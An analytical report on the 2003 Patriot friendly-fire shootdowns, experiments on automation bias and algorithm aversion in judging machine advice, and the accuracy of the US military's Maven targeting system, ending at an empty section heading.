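In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

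Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and a few other signs. The criteria were very broad because its programmers had written them to cover the many such missiles available around the world, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, however, Patriot might have failed to identify a missile that intelligence had overlooked.

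A working IFF reply would have prevented the shooting. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during its mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew had a procedure for returning without a working IFF set, but could use it only if they knew the set had failed. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure could have disabled both modes.

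The software also treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs that a track was a missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol, sent a query and took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

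The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds, perhaps because he was measuring a different interval. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software was likely to reclassify it once its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules, and it blamed the aircraft's transponder for the misidentification. The British inquiry identified eight contributing factors, including the rules of engagement and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriots were.

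### The false track near Karbala

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody. Pilots already feared the Patriots. UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White, a US Navy lieutenant who flew an F/A-18C from the carrier Kitty Hawk, named avoiding them as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. On 2 April a Patriot shot him down and killed him near Karbala.

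By then commanders wanted to check each target again before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the computers in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so that the system could choose a target but not fire. Then interference between radars produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

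The interceptor was a PAC-3, which searches for its target with its own seeker on the final approach and destroys it by hitting it. According to Hawley, there was no missile to find, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, even a perfect IFF system might not have cleared the track, because no aircraft was at the track's position to answer a query.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains how such "ghost tracks" arose. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. In a press account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a reporter travelling with a Patriot unit described operators who could not tell whether the missiles on their screens were real.

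Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If interference between the radars created the track, all three posts were repeating the same error, and their agreement was not independent evidence of a missile.

Investigators also found that the soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not specify how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence, and Patriot did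 not fire again in the campaign.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

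The first shortfall the board listed was identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. Military planners tended to assume that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships exchanged tracks and matched them up, but the links and software to do so were missing. A battery, the board wrote, "can be very much alone". The last shortfall was Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile.

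That ratio explains how a rare error could do so much damage. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights, but two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

The board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with the displays, software and training to support it. Its full report is classified, but Hawley quotes a recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

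### Were the crews to blame?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at the job the Army had given its crews, which was to supervise a machine that was usually right, notice when it was wrong, and take over within seconds.

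Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Patriot's designers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and tracks are ambiguous. In early studies, Hawley and his colleagues advised against using the automatic mode on aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it. Then Patriot appeared to do well against Scuds in 1991, where engagements were too fast for operators to control every step. Hawley writes that the Army became overconfident after the war and then cut both its crews' experience and their training. He warned about this in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

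An Army board of inquiry later criticised the training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls the result automation bias, which researchers have studied in controlled experiments. He does not mainly blame the crews, who had done what the Army taught them. In his view, a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, even when the rules require human control.

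*Machine Failing* traces the cause further back, to how the Army and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, developed the software. They fixed the requirements first and left most testing with users until the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. *Machine Failing* argues that more experience would not have helped operators reduce the risk much, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computer. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. *Machine Failing* explains Dhahran in a similar way: the specialists who knew about the clock error did not know how soldiers were using the system.

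The two accounts overlap a good deal, since *Machine Failing* draws heavily on Hawley's research and Hawley himself complains that development runs in one direction only. They differ over how much a better crew could have done, and the answer differs between the two shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no IFF reply, no wider picture and perhaps a minute to decide. A habit of doubt might have made them wait, but if the aircraft had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them, so the technical and organisational faults matter more in this case. Near Karbala, the officer's order was dangerous only because he did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. Better training, or a control that made someone confirm each launch, could have prevented that mistake.

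The Army later added such a control, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short and wrote that similar incidents kept happening in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire has continued with other forces and weapons. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 that December.

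### Which tests could have found the faults

Developmental tests could have found several of these faults, but others would have appeared only in a realistic operational test.

| Fault | Kind of test | What testers would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift | Developmental | Run the computer for four days and compare its time with an accurate clock |
| Criteria too broad | Developmental | Feed recorded flights of friendly aircraft, including descents to base, through the classification software |
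| No cockpit warning of a dead IFF set | Developmental | Cut the power to each part of the set in turn |
| Ghost tracks | Developmental, if large enough | Run several radars side by side while they follow the same aircraft |
| Missing codes and radio links | Operational | Deploy a battery with only the equipment that has arrived |
| Crews that trust a false classification | Operational | Insert false tracks without warning and count how many the crew rejects |
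| An order to get ready that causes a launch | Operational | Have battalion and battery staff work together under time pressure |

The last fault is partly a design fault. A bench test would confirm that a battery in automatic mode fires once its launcher is ready, and engineers might have recorded this as correct behaviour. Only an exercise would show that an officer in a hurry could forget that the battery will fire.

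Even a test with real soldiers can miss such problems. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would make up for Patriot's known classification errors, but never tested this assumption. Specialists in his own field also failed to warn of the problem. For years their assessments of Patriot focused on controls, displays and questionnaires, while the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it.

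In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent in the trial. The crews had not reached the required standard beforehand, and testers rewrote test events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls such a trial a "hollow test" because nobody can tell whether a bad result comes from the software or from the crew. For the same reason, the trial cannot show how much difference better training would have made in 2003. When the Army came to release the software, a formal plan was required to correct faults in the equipment but not faults in training.

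Rare errors are also hard to measure in tests. To be 95 per cent confident that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights, the rate in Iraq, testers would need about 61,000 flights in a row without a mistake. That is one and a half times as many as the coalition flew, and it assumes that the flights are independent and resemble those of the war. Simulation can supply that many flights, but it covers only the failures its designers thought to include. Testers can also make a known failure common on purpose, for instance by sending aircraft with dead IFF sets down the return routes. This shows how the system and its crew cope with the failure, but not how often it will happen in war.

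## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Accident reports cannot show whether the Patriot crews trusted their screens more than other people would have, or whether a different display would have changed their decisions. Researchers can test such questions in experiments by giving many people the same task, varying the advice, and counting how often it changes an answer for better or worse.

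### Two opposite errors

People can accept wrong advice from a machine, which is the danger of automation bias, or reject correct advice, which can be a sign of algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the cruiser Vincennes as an example of aversion to machine advice. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected its output. This overstates what Aegis did. The system recorded the aircraft's civil code and climb, but labeling the aircraft was up to an operator.

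Either error can make an officer and a machine perform worse together than one of them would alone. Suppose both classify the same 100 tracks as hostile or not hostile, and their mistakes are independent.

| Out of 100 tracks | Good machine, sceptical officer | Poor machine, trusting officer |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right when working alone | 80 | 80 |
| Machine right when working alone | 90 | 60 |
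| Both right | 72 | 48 |
| Only the machine right | 18 | 12 |
| Right advice that the officer then accepts | 9 | 9 |
| Only the officer right | 8 | 32 |
| Own right answers that the officer then keeps | 6 | 16 |
| Team right | 87 | 73 |

The team's score is the number of tracks both the officer and the machine get right, plus those where only the machine is right and the officer accepts its advice, plus those where only the officer is right and keeps their own answer. The sceptical officer rejects nine right answers from the machine and corrects only six of its mistakes, so the team scores 87, when the machine alone would have scored 90. The trusting officer gives up 16 right answers of their own and gains nine from the machine, so the team scores 73, when the officer alone would have scored 80. If the officers always knew whether to believe the machine or themselves, the teams would score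 98 and 92.

Teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which this happened.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by shape, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more, with 10 seconds for each of the easier pictures and 7 for the harder ones, which hid more of the aircraft. After most answers, participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

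Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. The researchers combined quiz answers, programming experience, use of AI products and exposure to news about AI into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent near the middle and dropped to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should.

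The curve is real, but it supports a weaker conclusion than that. It includes every switch, even those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high rate is not necessarily bad. The supposedly wary beginners also switched more often than the best-informed group. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so few were near the top of the scale.

Participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, about what guessing would produce. Those who got none right later switched after AI advice more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent of those who got all five. Harder pictures raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, but the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone, because these pictures also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

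### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Their error analysis used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against the guide.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds in which it was given. For the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

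Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Their trial counts cast doubt on this. If 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures and received AI advice on 44 per cent of them, they received advice in about 519 rounds, close to the paper's total of 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who answered correctly and kept their answer after the algorithm agreed were counted as rejecting correct advice. Since half the advice was correct and people seldom switched, a figure near 45 per cent could appear even if nobody distrusted the machine.

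The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is a more secure finding, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI background. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The adjustment for practice scores helps, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar.

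### Advice people ignored and advice they followed

Two smaller experiments produced nearly opposite results. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to guard a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of a vision model, and some of the labels were wrong.

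The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The cadets made many mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper clips of one scene, cadets chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle and about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore every label. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

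*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task that left participants much less sure of what they had seen. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

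When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In every 100 disagreements, then, they gave up about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. They were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, so they were not deferring blindly. But over all rounds the team was right about 63 per cent of the time, less often than the participants alone, because the robot was no more accurate than chance.

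The robot's agreement also did harm, though less obviously. Participants who heard it agree became more confident, by 16 per cent on average, although its opinion was random and added no evidence. An officer who reports being "very sure" after checking with such a system has no more evidence than before, just as software gains none by counting one sighting twice.

The results most plausibly differ because the Australian cadets could look at the stranger's hands while the label was on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check against. Holbrook's participants who gave way had an average initial confidence of 49 per cent, compared with 66 per cent among those who held firm. Other differences may have mattered too, including the warning about labels and a talking robot that many participants rated as intelligent. A commander who sees a symbol instead of the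 vehicle itself is usually closer to Holbrook's participants.

### Serving personnel and senior officers

The largest study with military personnel found no sign that they trusted the AI too much. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

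This study is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but it does not show whether they would notice a machine's mistake. Participants could approve fewer strikes on the software's advice and still approve the wrong ones. They could also trust the software too much while trusting human analysts even more. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study, and calls for more research on the conditions that push people towards each error.

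Lushenko instead measured how much officers say they trust a system. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges using a conjoint experiment, which combines features at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Every officer rated nine imagined uses of AI in a large war. These differed in nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

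Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 points lower for systems in the highest casualty band than for those that killed no more than two civilians. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 points.

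The officers evidently cared about accuracy when a description stated it, but in a command post they would have to infer it from test reports and experience. The trust officers report also may not predict their behaviour. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warns that officers may approve tools they distrust. An officer might also express distrust of AI in a survey but follow its advice during a night shift.

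### What time pressure does

A medical study tested time pressure more cleanly, with trained specialists doing a familiar task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. Both times, half the images had a time limit.

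AI advice improved the experts' estimates overall. It also led them to abandon correct estimates for inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts moved their estimates further towards the AI's.

Researchers measure such movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

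If an analyst first counts 40 vehicles, the software reports 60 and the analyst settles on 50, the analyst has given the software's advice a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the software is as good as the analyst and makes different mistakes, but too high if the software is much worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, while family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI moved 54 per cent. In a related statistical model, the pathologists in their own study gave the AI's figure nearly as much influence as their first estimate, and more when they were hurried.

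Other studies of time pressure disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less, possibly because hurried people use whatever is quickest. A pathologist can read a number faster than count cells, but a soldier looking at a rifle may find it quicker to judge by eye than to read a label.

### Testing the remedies

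The most direct military evidence is on explanations. In the Israeli experiments, people approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from software than when it came from a human, but more detailed information removed the difference. This shows that explanations can reduce aversion to machine advice. Whether they improve decisions depends on whether people accept more of the right recommendations or just more recommendations overall. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The research they cite also suggests that designs work best when they make users check the output.

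Telling people how reliable a source is can also change what they do. The West Point cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases after advice from a source described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The matched civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust among the cadets. But the "well tested" source was right no more often than the other, because the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random. The cadets' response was sensible given what they were told, but a badly calibrated confidence score could mislead users like them more than people who ignore it.

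These descriptions also applied to the whole system, whereas a confidence score on a battlefield picture changes from one track to the next. None of these experiments ran a proper test of such scores, which would compare a calibrated score, an inflated score and no score on the same tracks.

None of the experiments made participants wait before accepting advice. Rosbach's results suggest that more time could limit the size of errors. But Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. A pause probably helps only if the officer can check the advice against a source outside the display.

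The case for training rests mostly on comparisons between people who already differed. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, and more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. Both findings are encouraging, but researchers did not randomly assign the training or the experience. The Australian result also suggests that people told only that a system makes mistakes may stop using it even where it is right. Training that shows which mistakes a system makes, such as confusing a descending jet with a missile, would give a crew a reason to doubt some outputs and accept others.

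Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's advice is a popular idea because they can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues all did this with every participant, so their experiments have no advice-first group for comparison. Holbrook's participants reversed most of their answers when the machine disagreed, even after committing to them. The practice is clearly useful in testing because it records what the officer thought before seeing the machine's advice. Without that record, testers can't tell whether the officer got a right answer from the machine or already had it.

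### From the laboratory to the command post

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show which conditions make people rely on a machine. The link between uncertainty and reliance appeared among both online volunteers and Holbrook's participants, and it probably holds for officers too. The percentages are much less likely to apply to officers. A tired watch team that has worked with one system for months differs from a person who uses an unnamed algorithm for 12 minutes. Officers also answer to superiors, share a screen with colleagues and know that a mistake may kill someone. Lushenko acknowledges that even the senior officers he studied answered without the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

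The largest difference between these experiments and fielded systems may be how often the advice is wrong. About half the advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong, while a fielded system might be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hawley described the same problem in Patriot crews. Short experiments in which advice is often wrong may therefore underestimate how often an experienced crew would accept a rare error.

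Measuring directly how officers respond to wrong advice takes a lot of crew time. An officer who receives 40 recommendations an hour from a system that is right 99 per cent of the time will see a wrong one every two and a half hours on average. Testers would need about 125 hours to observe 50 responses to wrong advice. They could finish sooner by planting extra errors, but a crew that notices several in one morning will start checking more carefully than it would in normal service.

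## The Maven Smart System and the accuracy of its detections

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and planning strikes on them. Researchers set the error rate of a machine's advice in an experiment, but Maven's error rate in the field has to be measured, and few such measurements are public.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. The project trained computer-vision models to search the footage. In 2018, after employees protested, Google, an early supplier, decided not to renew its contract. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that shows the models' detections alongside other intelligence.

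Much of the public information about Maven comes from Palantir or from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises the neutrality of Manson's book but notes that officials may sometimes have given her a curated view.

### What goes in and what appears on the screen

In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar, infrared, intercepted signals and documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the number has since grown significantly. It describes a map that brings all these sources together. Double counting is an obvious risk with so many feeds, but the paper does not describe how the software recognises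 when two of them carry the same sighting.

The vision models search images for objects such as vehicles, ships and people. They examine each frame of a video separately. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that this made the markings flicker on and off in the first version, because the model found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also marked far too many things. Analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it, until the project sent a specialist to work beside them and adjust it. A marking drawn as a solid blob instead of an open box could also hide a weapon on someone's shoulder.

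On the current map, a yellow box marks a possible target and a blue box marks something that forces should not hit, such as a hospital, a school or a friendly unit. A blue box can protect a school only if someone has recorded that the building is a school. The school that an American missile hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was not labeled as one on US intelligence maps, according to a preliminary assessment described in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

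A user who selects a yellow box can compare the distance, fuel and arrival time of the aircraft or launchers that could strike the target. The software can also rank them. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

People still approve the strikes, but they do less of the work that leads up to them. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 describes a decision cycle with six points where a person used to act. Maven had taken over at three of them, one under human supervision.

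### What the language models add

Palantir connects Maven to large language models through a separate product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, and build assistants for particular jobs. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

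Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Klare reports that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up new lists after reading damage reports. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson explains that the language models speed up the steps after targets are found in the images. Claude does not find the targets itself.

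Language models seem to speed up Maven's targeting a great deal. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day without them and 5,000 with them, or one every 17 seconds. A large staff can share the work, but someone still has to check where each target came from. A model that summarises thousands of detections also inherits their errors, and its fluent summary can make those errors harder to notice.

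Anthropic's part in Maven became uncertain in 2026. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then named it a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their defence work, and Anthropic went to court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them would run in Maven. Any replacement would need its own tests, since results from Claude would be weak evidence of how a different model behaves.

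### How widely militaries use it

Every US combatant command now uses Maven. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reported that by September the department was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgeting. The US Army is also building it into its training and education, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026). NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025.

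The number of users is less certain. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolated that figure from a claim by Palantir, Maven's supplier, that the total doubles every six months.

### The accuracy figures from 2024

Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall to 30 per cent in snow or cloud, or when it searched for a new type of object.

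In March 2026 Air Force Times reported the numbers slightly differently. It attributed them to Pentagon data, applied the 60 per cent figure to objects in general and put the rate in bad conditions below 30 per cent. A tank in the open is easier to recognise than many other objects, so the average for everything Maven looks for could be quite different from the rate for tanks.

Neither account specifies how many images were used, what type of sensor took them, how long the soldiers had to look at them or whether Maven analysed the same ones. The 84 per cent figure may also be specific to one corps. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

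The most important missing figure is the rate of false alarms. If "60 per cent" means that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks, it measures recall, and a model could score 100 per cent by putting a box around everything. It also matters whether the testers counted tanks or frames of video. If a model detected a tank in 60 per cent of frames and its errors were independent, it would miss the tank in ten consecutive frames only about once in 10,000 times. In practice it would do so more often, because a tank under a camouflage net is hard to see in every frame.

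A detector that is worse than people can still help them, depending on how they use it. Suppose soldiers find 84 of 100 tanks, Maven finds 60, and their errors are independent. If both search every image, together they find about 94. If the soldiers look only at the boxes Maven has drawn, and recognise 84 per cent of the tanks inside them, they find about 50. Checking only the boxes takes far less labour, and it is the only practical method when there are too many images for people to search.

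### How accuracy changed from place to place

Other figures from Maven's history vary so much that a single accuracy rate would mean little. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that, a week after its first combat trials in the Middle East, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. In Somalia, where the project deployed models the same month, more than half the detections were wrong, according to Kraus's account of the book. Both figures could be right, because they come from different places and the Somali one is the share of detections that were false, which can be high even when a model finds most of the objects it is meant to detect.

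The models were later less accurate in new surroundings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, models that were right 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan were right 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, accuracy fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so a commander relying on them could have wasted a missile on a wreck.

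These are clear cases of distribution shift. To correct for it, the US military collected satellite images of the Russian column outside Kyiv and asked its suppliers to retrain the models on them, sometimes overnight. The models' scores recovered, though Manson told The Wire China that this took time, which a force might not have in the first days of a war. Training one model can require 10,000 accurately labelled images. Early on, the project used volunteers from the armed services to label them, some of whom got so fed up with the dull work that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

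Maven's models have changed many times since the 2024 comparison, so they may well be much better now, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison. CSIS writes that by all accounts performance has improved dramatically, but it gives no detection rates. The most recent evidence on a specific task is mixed. Since 2023 the military has gathered a huge collection of images of Chinese ships, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson says accuracy at sea still falls short of what anyone would want, and on a drone boat with one camera, spray can make the software lose its target.

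### A model that was confidently wrong

A detection model's confidence scores may not fall when its accuracy does, which makes uneven accuracy harder for users to cope with. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of this problem in an experimental US Air Force model, separate from Maven.

Engineers first gave the model data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and it performed well. They then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. The model was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its reported confidence was 90 per cent.

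Such overconfidence does more damage when other software combines the score with further evidence. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1, while 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, so the model overstated the odds by a factor of 27. To cancel that error, the next source's report would have to be 27 times as likely when the model was wrong as when it was right.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and we can't tell from his account which change caused the failure. He also gave only round figures and no sample size. The example is still useful because this kind of change is ordinary. Any force that moves a model from a drone to a satellite changes the viewing angle. Militaries also have few pictures of an opponent's missiles from unusual angles, so these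 gaps in the training data are hard to fill, and developers have resorted to training on artificial images.

A tester could have caught the problem by checking calibration separately for each sensor and angle. Calibration might have looked excellent in a test that used only slanted views.

### Why most alerts can be false

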